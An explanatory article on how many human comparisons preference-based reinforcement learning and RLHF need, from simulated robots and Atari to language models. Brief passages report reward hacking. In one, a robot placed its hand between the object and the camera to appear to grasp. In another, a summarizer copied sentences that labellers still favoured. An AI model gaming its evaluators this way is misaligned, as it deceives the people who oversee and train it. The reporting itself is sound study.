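# How many human comparisons it takes to learn preferences over trajectories

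## How a comparison trains a reward model, and what counts as enough comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an AI agent from people's judgements about its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number after each action, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks nobody knows how to write such a rule, although most people can tell when the task has gone well. The preference-based method therefore asks a person which of two pieces of behaviour is better. A neural network is fitted to the answers and then supplies the reward. When the agent is a language model, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Published systems have used from under a thousand comparisons, for simulated robots, to hundreds of thousands or more, for language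 models.

### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to do backflips in this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A backflip is easy to judge by eye but hard to define in a formula. At each time step, a rule called the policy, here a neural network, turns an observation (the state of the body) into an action (the forces at the joints). A trajectory is the complete sequence of observations and actions in one run, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, here about a second and a half of video. A separate network, the reward model, scores behaviour.

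Training repeats five steps:

1. The policy controls the robot and produces trajectories. At the start it acts at random.
2. The program cuts pairs of segments out of those trajectories.
3. A person watches both clips and picks the one that comes closer to a backflip. The person may also call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the program drops the pair.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the answers so far.
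5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its behaviour earns higher scores from the reward model.

These steps run at the same time, so the person keeps seeing clips of the robot's current behaviour. The reward model is useful because it can score far more behaviour than anyone could watch. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and found the resulting flip "a lot less elegant".

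### From an answer to a change in the scores

The reward model gives a score to every time step, and the scores in a segment add up to a total. Write R(A) and R(B) for the totals of two segments. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns them into a predicted answer:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−Δ)], where Δ = R(A) − R(B)

The quantity Δ is the reward gap. When the gap is zero, the prediction is 50%, and it approaches certainty as the gap widens. The longer version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) compares this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability of a win.

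Fitting the reward model means making the answers that people actually gave as probable as possible. The measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

loss = −[μ(A) ln P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) ln P(B preferred to A)]

Here μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0 if the person chose A, and the reverse if the person chose B. For a tie, both are 1/2. The program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss over all pairs.

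Suppose A totals 3 and B totals 2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if they choose B. The slope of the loss with respect to R(A) is the predicted probability of A minus μ(A), which is −0.27 if the person chooses A and +0.73 if they choose B. Training moves against the slope, so a choice of A raises A's total and lowers B's, and a choice of B does the reverse by almost three times as much. With a step of 0.1 applied directly to the totals, a choice of B changes them from 3 and 2 to about 2.93 and 2.07, and the prediction falls from 73% to 70%.

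A real training step changes the network's weights rather than the totals directly, so it also shifts the scores of similar moments in other clips. A few hundred answers can therefore shape the scores of millions of time steps. The network has to infer which moment in a clip decided an answer, because the answer doesn't include that information. The answers also don't fix a zero point, since adding the same amount to both totals leaves every prediction unchanged. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the scores to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

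### Why people compare and do not score

An answer with two possible outcomes carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. In the example above, where A is the favourite at 73%, the answer carries at most about 0.84 bits. Nine hundred two-outcome answers carry at most 900 bits, which would fit in a single text message. A score from 1 to 5 can carry up to 2.3 bits, and you can also tell from two items' scores which is better. Asking for comparisons instead of scores therefore seems to discard information.

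This argument wrongly treats the error in people's judgements as the same in both formats. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) tested this in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 workers either to compare items or to score them, according to the paper's successor, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). Orderings worked out from the scores usually contained more errors than orderings people gave directly, and the scores took longer to collect. The 2014 paper's explanation is that people do not compare two things by scoring each one and then looking at the difference.

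Later studies support the claim about reliability more firmly than the claim about speed. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gesture clips, the reliability coefficient between judges was 0.77 for pairwise choices and 0.62 for ratings, and the pairwise pages took about six seconds less. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways. Agreement on the ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts gave about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the counts. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), however, found no significant time saving among its eight participants, probably because a comparison doubles the reading.

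Comparisons can also train a reward model better than scores when neither contains human error. In one test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a program supplied either perfect comparisons or the exact total reward of each segment. On the simulated robots, the reward model learned much better from comparisons, likely because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari video games, neither format was consistently better. Comparisons cannot provide an absolute scale, so Zhao and colleagues needed ratings for that. An agent in training can mostly do without one because it only has to learn which behaviour earns more.

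### Four meanings of "needed"

When researchers report that a task needed a certain number of comparisons, that number is often just the label budget, meaning how many the study collected. OpenAI wrote in 2017 that its algorithm "needed 900 bits of feedback" to learn the backflip, but 900 was the label budget, not a minimum. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons. Its method was different (the robot first explores without feedback, and training reuses old experience), so 50 might not have been enough for the 2017 algorithm.

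A more informative figure is the smallest number of comparisons with which a method matched some baseline, usually an agent trained on the real reward. Christiano and colleagues tried 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels, which are answers from a program that knows the reward, on eight simulated robotics tasks. They also collected 700 answers from people. With 700 labels they nearly matched the baseline on all eight tasks. The precision of such a result depends on how closely spaced the tested numbers are, so this experiment doesn't show whether 500 labels would have been enough.

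"Enough" can also mean the point where quality levels off as comparisons are added, though sometimes there is no clear point. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained language-model reward models on 600 to 300,000 synthetic labels and measured how much the best responses improved. The improvement followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, half of the gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000, and the other half takes the remaining 290,000. Whether 10,000 is enough depends on whether the second half of the gain is worth the cost of the extra comparisons.

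A theoretical bound is a different kind of number again, since it follows from assumptions about the problem and not from a training run. Aouad and colleagues prove one for a simplified world in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, the average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

σ √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Read backwards, the formula gives the fewest comparisons that could possibly produce a given gain. Raising the target from two standard deviations to three multiplies that minimum by about fourteen. No method can beat the bound within those assumptions, but a real system may need far more than the bound requires.

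### What the number is measured against

Every one of these meanings except the bare budget presupposes some measure of quality, and researchers use several.

True return is the total reward that the finished policy collects under a reward function that the experimenters know and the agent never sees. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks for preference-based learning, divides true return by the return of an agent trained on the real reward, so a value of 1 means the two returns are equal. The measure is exact and easy to compute, but it exists only for tasks whose reward someone has already written down. The written reward may also be poor. In the *PEBBLE* experiments, a simulated two-legged walker earned the maximum score while using one leg, and Lee and colleagues needed 200 human answers to get it walking on both. True return could not show this improvement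 because the one-legged walk already had the maximum score.

Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the reward model gives the preferred item the higher score. Human win rate is the share of pairs in which people prefer the new system's output to a rival's, so it depends on the rival and the judges. People can also be fooled. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping. Such a policy could win human approval and still have a true return near zero.

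For language models, held-out accuracy is the usual proxy for the quality of the trained policy, but it is imperfect. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 under best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. It was 0.61 under PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model itself. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

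Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a wider split in *RewardBench 2*. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. In 17 PPO runs, the score helped identify weak reward models, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different model family than the policy. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.366 between accuracy and results after training. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, because the accuracies varied so little, from 73% to 76%.

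Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain how a reward model with perfect accuracy can still train a policy badly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much the scores differ among the responses the policy is likely to write. If those scores are nearly equal, the policy gets almost no signal. They prove that the time needed to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the scores' variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. Accuracy also counts every wrong ordering as equally bad, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some do no harm to training or even help it. Enough comparisons to reach 75% accuracy may therefore not be enough to train a good policy.

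### Comparisons and hours

The number of comparisons doesn't measure the total effort, because some comparisons take much longer than others. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. Text takes longer because the annotator has to read both items first. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query took 419 seconds on average, roughly a hundred times as long. Annotators also vary in speed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators' median times for rating a pair of 500-word stories on six qualities ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (2026) spent 242 hours on about 3,000 judgements of legal work, or nearly five minutes each. Half were comparisons and half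 were scores against a rubric. The lawyers' time was worth an estimated $48,500.

In robotics, too, the number of comparisons can be a poor guide to the human time they take. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* used about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work in which people compared whole trajectories, but its clips were so short that it took less than ten times as much human time. The paper estimates that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Halving the number of labels would have saved $18. At 419 seconds an answer, 5,000 labels would take some 580 hours and cost over $4,000 at the same wage.

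## Comparison counts in simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Even with about an eighth as many comparisons, the robot tasks came closer than the Atari games to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning. Later studies of simulated robots have used between 20 and 50,000 comparisons.

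### Eight robot tasks with 700 comparisons each

The eight tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of them, a simulated body (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah or Ant) has to travel to the right. In another, an arm has to reach a dot, and in the last two, a cart has to keep one or two pendulums upright.

In the standard versions of some of these tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. The agent would learn from that ending alone that falling is bad, so Christiano and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. They also removed the usual penalty for large joint forces, because people can't see forces in a video.

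The labellers were contractors who received only a short description of each task. For Cheetah, they were told that the robot should move to the right as fast as possible. For Hopper, they were told to judge movement to the right first and use the height of the robot's centre to break ties. At three to five seconds per answer, 700 answers take between 35 minutes and an hour.

Training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward, and 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than the true reward, even though they contain no information that it lacks. The paper suggests this may be because the reward model also assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward, which gives the agent useful feedback earlier. Human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task, except on Ant, where they were more useful.

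Training on a learned reward was less stable than training on the true reward, and results varied more between runs. A single run with 700 labels could therefore perform noticeably worse than the average.

### Seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons each

For the games, the reward model took screen images as input. The researchers blacked out the score so that the network couldn't read the reward from it. Contractors played each game for five minutes to become familiar with it, then compared 1.7-second clips. The first 500 comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, and the rate of labelling fell as training went on.

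At any one time, the program trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight. The figure of 5,500 is the total number of labels collected.

Synthetic labels show how well the method performs when every answer is correct. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 of these labels matched or nearly matched agents trained on the game's score. On Seaquest and Q\*bert, they learned more slowly but eventually came close. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never matched them. The Space Invaders agent often passed the first level, and the Breakout agent reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels.

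On most games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, and often matched agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. But on Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the real score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it earns few points to learn from, but the labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing.

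### Behaviours with no written reward

Besides the backflip, which took 900 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues taught two behaviours that the benchmarks had no reward for. Teaching the Half-Cheetah robot to run forward on one leg took 800 comparisons and less than an hour. Another agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with the other cars in Enduro instead of passing them. It stayed almost exactly level much of the time, but changes in the background confused it.

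These counts are weaker evidence than the benchmark results. The researchers gave the answers themselves, and they understood the method and knew exactly what they wanted to see. The agents could also be judged only from videos, because there was no true return to measure them against. The experiments show that an expert can produce a recognisable new behaviour with about a thousand labels.

### What extra labels bought in nine games

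Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) varied the number of labels more systematically in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, training agents with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels on nine games. Six of the games came from the earlier study. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, require a lot of exploration before an agent scores. At the study's rate of 750 labels an hour, the labeling would take a person about 9, 4.5, 2.3 and 1.5 hours, but a program supplied the labels in most runs. Some agents began by imitating recordings of an expert player, and others learned only from the comparisons.

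The table gives approximate scores for agents without recordings, next to the scores from the 2017 study. All of these agents learned from synthetic labels.

| Game | 2018 study, 3,400 labels | 2018 study, 6,800 labels | 2017 study, 3,300 labels | 2017 study, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
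| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

In the 2018 study, doubling the labels raised the score in three games, made no difference in Pong, and lowered the score in BeamRider and Q\*bert. Some of these changes are probably due to luck. In Breakout, for example, the score depends heavily on whether the agent happens to discover that it can tunnel behind the wall of bricks.

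The two studies used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and in some games the choice of algorithm affected scores far more than the number of labels did. On Enduro, the 2017 algorithm scored zero with either number of labels, while the 2018 algorithm scored at least 1,400. On BeamRider, the 2017 algorithm scored more than twice as high as the 2018 one. The 2017 agent failed on Enduro because it couldn't find its way to a reward, so its scores there don't show that 5,500 labels were too few.

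The same problem explains why recordings made extra labels more useful. Without recordings, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye with any of the four label budgets, and extra labels didn't help on Hero. If an agent never reaches a reward, neither clip in a pair contains one, so the answer is a tie, and more ties add very little. Agents that started from recordings improved on all three games as the number of labels rose. On Q\*bert, an agent with recordings and the smallest budget beat an agent with the largest budget and no recordings.

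The remaining games show no common pattern:

- On BeamRider, extra labels helped agents that had recordings. Without recordings, the score peaked at a low budget and then fell.
- On Enduro, extra labels helped only agents without recordings. The trained agents easily outplayed the expert, so imitating the expert held them back.
- On Pong, very few synthetic labels were enough, but human labels gave much better results at 6,800 than at 3,400.
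- On Breakout and Seaquest, there was no clear trend.

Seaquest shows why more labels may not fix a bad policy. The player controls a submarine that has to surface for air, but none of the agents learned to. As in the 2017 study, the researchers had replaced the end of a game with a small penalty, and the agent could earn more than it lost by using the extra time to shoot. The comparisons also did not convey how much more valuable it was to collect all the divers and bring them up than to shoot enemies. A labeller gives the same answer whether the rewards are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the size of the difference only if it happens to get other comparisons that link the two clips through clips with rewards in between.

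With recordings, about 1,000 comparisons were enough for agents to beat those that only imitated the recordings in seven of the nine games. But even agents trained with recordings, 6,800 synthetic labels and some automatically generated comparisons did worse than agents trained by the same algorithm on the real score in every game except Pong and Private Eye. They scored 35,000 against 106,000 on Hero, and 500 against 12,400 on Seaquest.

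### Budgets since 2021

For robot walking and running tasks, later studies have used numbers of comparisons close to the 2017 figures. Lee and colleagues tested *PEBBLE* on three of these tasks and found that 1,400 synthetic labels were enough to match training on the true reward. They also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, but even with 2,100 labels it fell short of the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

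Tasks that involved handling objects used many more labels. Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm does things such as opening a door or pressing a button. Lee and colleagues used between 2,500 and 10,000 labels for four of these tasks, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and for sweeping an object into a hole. A person giving 750 labels an hour would need 67 hours to give 50,000, but a program gave the labels in these experiments. When the researchers labelled comparisons themselves to teach new behaviours, they gave 50 or 200 labels and spent at most an hour.

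In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues again used thousands of synthetic labels for object-handling tasks. They ruled out human labellers because a benchmark has to test many algorithms quickly.

Budgets in recent papers are often far smaller. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested budgets as low as 150 synthetic labels on two Meta-World tasks. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment with 400 human labels for one skill, opening a window. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) used 50 or 500 labels per task, some of them human. The table gives the number of labels for each trained policy, with commas or "or" between budgets tested separately.

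| Source | Task | Labels | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, *PEBBLE* | Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped locomotion | 400, 700 or 1,400 | Program | Matched training on the true reward at 1,400 |
| Lee and colleagues, *PEBBLE* | Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 | Program | Matched training on the true reward |
| Lee and colleagues, *PEBBLE* | Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 or 50,000 | Program | Matched training on the true reward |
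| Lee and colleagues, *PEBBLE* | Swinging a pole; Hopper backflip | 50 each | The researchers | Learned the behaviour, judging by video |
| Lee and colleagues, *PEBBLE* | Waving a leg; walking on two legs | 200 each | The researchers | Learned the behaviour, judging by video |
| Lee and colleagues, *B-Pref* | Walker, Quadruped | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 | Program | Did well with correct answers, often badly with wrong ones |
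| Lee and colleagues, *B-Pref* | Button Press, Sweep Into | 10,000 or 20,000 | Program | PEBBLE did much better than the rebuilt 2017 method |
| *Residual Reward Models* | Window Open | 400 | Five volunteers | Learned faster than PEBBLE, which struggled |
| Taranovic and colleagues | Ten Meta-World tasks | 50 or 500 | Program | Average success of 51% with 50 and 78% with 500 |
| Taranovic and colleagues | Walker2d locomotion | 50 or 500 | Program | Return of 235 with 50 and 1,023 with 500 |
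| Taranovic and colleagues | Button Press, Door Open | 50 | Ten people, one per policy | Success of 56% and 86% |

Most of these budgets, including all the large ones, consist of synthetic labels. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) describes this as usual in robotics research on human preferences and attributes it to cost. A budget of 10,000 for pressing a button is therefore the number of questions a program answered. It doesn't show that a person could teach the skill by answering 10,000 questions, or would need to answer that many.

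The human budgets in the table are all 400 or lower, and several of the labellers were not typical users. The PEBBLE and *CLARIFY* (2025) researchers labelled clips themselves, giving 20 or 100 answers per run in *CLARIFY*. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* were unfamiliar with the training algorithm, but their screen displayed each clip's total reward, so their answers may have been closer to the true reward than answers from the video alone. That method also started from a rough hand-written reward, so the 400 labels were needed only to correct it.

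### Fifty comparisons each from ten people

Taranovic and colleagues recruited ten people from outside the research team. Each person compared 50 pairs of videos for Button Press and 50 for Door Open, and could not call a tie. For each task, the researchers trained ten separate policies, each on one person's 50 answers, so the results show how well a policy can be learned from 50 comparisons rather than from all 500 collected for that task.

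The policies averaged 56% success on Button Press and 86% on Door Open. With 50 synthetic labels, the same method reached 82% and 65%. Plain imitation shifted in the same way between the two experiments, from 69% to 45% on Button Press and from 48% to 74% on Door Open, so the recordings in each experiment may explain much of the difference. The results therefore don't show that people judge Button Press badly and Door Open well. The method's lead over most rivals on Door Open remained statistically significant after a strict correction, but its lead over the best rival on Button Press was a point or two, well within the margin of error.

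These 50 labels also had a different purpose from the thousands in *PEBBLE*. A PEBBLE agent starts with no skill and has to discover how to open a door. PAWS starts with recordings from four policies, ranging from poor to nearly perfect, and uses the labels to help work out which recordings to copy. Across the ten tasks with 50 synthetic labels, it succeeded 51% of the time, against 46% for plain imitation, so most of the skill at that budget came from the recordings.

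With 500 labels the gap was much wider, at 78% against 57%. The gain depended on the task: peg insertion went from 23% to 82%, while button pressing stayed at 82%. The larger budget also included more recorded behaviour, which is why imitation improved too, so the extra answers can't account for the whole gain.

### Physical robots

Each attempt on a physical robot takes time, and the reinforcement learning algorithms common in simulation need too many attempts. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a policy on recorded attempts and human judgements of them. Their robot arm learned to put a cube in a chosen bowl, fold shorts, move toast onto a plate and set a table.

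People watched two complete attempts, named the qualities that mattered, such as speed or carefulness, and chose the better attempt on each quality. A single overall choice would be ambiguous if one attempt was faster and the other safer. Across these four tasks and two simulated ones, the method beat methods that used one overall comparison, or only a success signal, by 38 percentage points. One pair of attempts can produce several labels, so the label counts can't be compared directly with those in the table above.

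Ni and colleagues also tested their method on four tasks with a physical robot and found that it learned faster than the alternatives, as it had in simulation. The method picks pairs of clips in which the robot moves visibly and in different directions, which makes them easier for a person to compare.

### Why a few hundred labels can be enough

According to Christiano and colleagues, each reward in the 2017 robot tasks is at most a quadratic function of the measurements that the reward model receives, such as distances, positions and velocities. A quadratic function of 10 measurements has 65 coefficients, excluding the constant, which comparisons can't determine. With 30 measurements it has 495. Most of these coefficients hardly matter, so 700 yes-or-no answers don't need to determine all 495 precisely, which they couldn't do. The instruction for Cheetah, for example, mentions only speed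 to the right.

Each answer also helps by shifting the scores of similar moments elsewhere. If a labeller prefers a clip in which Cheetah runs at three metres per second to one in which it runs at two, the network can raise its scores for fast running in general. Each clip lasts 15 to 60 time steps, so 700 pairs contain 21,000 to 84,000 steps.

A reward model can also be useful without predicting every answer. In the Enduro experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value. Points in Enduro build up continuously with speed, so the program often preferred one of two nearly identical clips, and the reward model couldn't distinguish them. But the model still learned that crashes were bad, and the agent played well.

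Atari rewards are harder to learn partly because the network has to recognise objects on a screen before it can score anything, though this may not be the main difficulty. Ibarz and colleagues gave the reward model parts of a network already trained on photographs, and this reduced the number of labels needed only slightly, on a few games. But photographs look very different from Atari screens, so the result is inconclusive. Rare rewards are a better-supported explanation for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where most pairs of clips contain no reward.

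The large comparison counts for Meta-World are more puzzling, since the reward model also receives positions instead of images in those tasks. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues changed the starting positions and goals between attempts. The reward model then had to learn how the hand, the object and the goal relate to each other, which is more complicated than learning that faster is better. The clips were also only 10 time steps long, compared with 50 for walking, so each answer covered less behaviour.

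## Comparison counts in language models

Published counts for language models range from 5,000 to more than a million. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used 5,000 human choices to make a model continue stories more cheerfully. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, lists 1,418,091 comparisons.

The training loop is much the same as for Hopper's backflip, but three things change. A trajectory is now a whole response to a prompt, and the reward model gives it one score instead of scoring every time step. The prompts also cover many tasks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's InstructGPT mostly on prompts from customers. Fewer than half asked for free-form writing, and the rest asked for things such as brainstorming, factual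 answers, rewriting and summaries. Finally, the reward model starts as a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text. Researchers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

Pretraining reduces the number of comparisons needed. A pretrained network can already tell a cheerful sentence from a gloomy one, so the comparisons only have to establish that people prefer the cheerful one. A general assistant needs more comparisons because its reward model must judge poems, code and medical advice, and a comparison of two poems teaches it little about code.

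### From 5,000 choices to 1.4 million

Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human choices. Paid workers read a book excerpt and four possible continuations, then picked the most positive one. A model trained on 5,000 of these choices wrote continuations that beat the original model's 88% of the time. A second model, trained to write vivid descriptions, won 86% of the time. Using 20,000 choices made almost no difference, as the 5,000-choice models still won 48% and 47% of the time, respectively, against models trained on the larger set. Quality dropped only with fewer than 5,000 choices. The researchers suggest that learning a style takes little data, citing earlier evidence that language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples.

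A stricter test required more answers. A program answered according to a known sentiment score, and a small model needed 20,000 to 60,000 of these answers to perform nearly as well as one trained directly on the score.

Summarization was harder, and results were erratic when the same team trained models on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 choices. On Reddit posts, the 60,000-choice model beat the 15,000-choice model 79% of the time but beat the 30,000-choice model only 40% of the time. On news articles, the 60,000-choice model beat the 30,000-choice model and narrowly lost to the 15,000-choice one. Much of this is probably noise, because training runs vary a lot and repeating them with human labellers was expensive.

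The labels also trained the model to do the wrong thing. After 60,000 choices, it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Workers still preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, perhaps because looking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy. More labels from the same workers wouldn't have stopped the copying.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore spent more effort on each label. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and gave them regular feedback. Before comparing two summaries, a labeller wrote down what each one seemed to mean without having seen the original post. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, which took thousands of hours. They trained four successive reward models, each on all the labels collected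 so far, which numbered about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700. People preferred the final smaller model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate the human summaries.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to many with InstructGPT. They collected rankings of four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

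Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In 118,000 of them, workers asked for help with something and chose the more helpful response. In the other 44,000, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which training then treated as the worse one. These counts exclude pairs on which workers expressed only the weakest preference. The comparisons came from about 40,000 conversations, with a typical conversation supplying about four.

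The Llama 2 count is almost nine times larger. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and said how strongly they preferred their choice. The conversations averaged 3.9 turns.

The total is large partly because Meta kept having to collect new data. Each round of training changed how the model wrote, and a reward model can quickly become inaccurate on unfamiliar writing. Meta therefore gathered comparisons in weekly batches, using responses from the latest models. It used the 1.4 million comparisons across five successive versions of the chat model, so the total doesn't show that a single round of training needs a million.

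### How rankings inflate the count

Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings contain between 198,000 and 1.19 million pairs, depending on how many responses each prompt had. Labellers can produce pairs faster by ranking because they read each prompt only once.

The pairs in a ranking are not independent. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C, so comparing A with C adds no information. In a ranking of nine responses, the eight neighbouring pairs determine the other 28. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking can carry at most 18.5 bits, about half the 36 bits that 36 independent comparisons could carry. A ranking of four responses can carry at most 4.6 bits, compared with 6 bits for six independent comparisons. By this measure, the InstructGPT rankings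 are worth at most 150,000 to 610,000 independent comparisons. They are probably worth less, because one person misreading one prompt can make all 36 pairs in a ranking unreliable.

Ouyang and colleagues found that treating the pairs as separate examples did real damage. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned the particular examples at the expense of new ones. Each of nine ranked responses appears in eight pairs, so the network was in effect seeing the same text eight times. The solution was to process all the pairs from one prompt together and average their losses:

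loss for one prompt = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ ln P(higher-ranked response preferred to lower-ranked response)

The sum runs over every pair in the ranking. Accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably, and computation fell because the network had to process each response only once. Dividing by the number of pairs also gives each prompt equal weight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that prompts with more responses would otherwise count for more because they generate more pairs. A ranking of nine responses, which has 36 pairs, would have six times the weight of a ranking of four, which has six.

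Choosing the best of four responses is an intermediate case, because it shows that one response beats the other three but doesn't rank those three. The table lists the annotators' judgments separately from the number of pairs derived from them.

| Source | Task | What annotators gave | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Continuing stories in a given style | 5,000 choices of the best of four | 15,000 |
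| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries | Up to 60,000 choices of the best of four | Up to 180,000 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons | 64,832 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Many kinds of instruction | About 33,000 rankings of four to nine | 198,000 to 1.19 million |
| Bai and colleagues | Conversation | About 162,000 comparisons | About 162,000 |
| *Llama 2* | Conversation | 1,418,091 comparisons | 1,418,091 |

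Some of these counts include repeated questions. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five workers each and counted every answer, so their 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 different questions.

Papers can also report different sizes for the same dataset. Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 summary comparisons, but *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a study of feedback from AI models, lists 92,000 for their dataset and *Llama 2* lists 176,625. The public release also included comparisons collected for evaluation, which may explain the larger figures. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* lists just over 40,000 training examples for Anthropic's helpfulness data, while *Llama 2* lists 122,387 comparisons, probably because *RLAIF vs. RLHF* used only part of the data.

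### How accuracy grows with the number of comparisons

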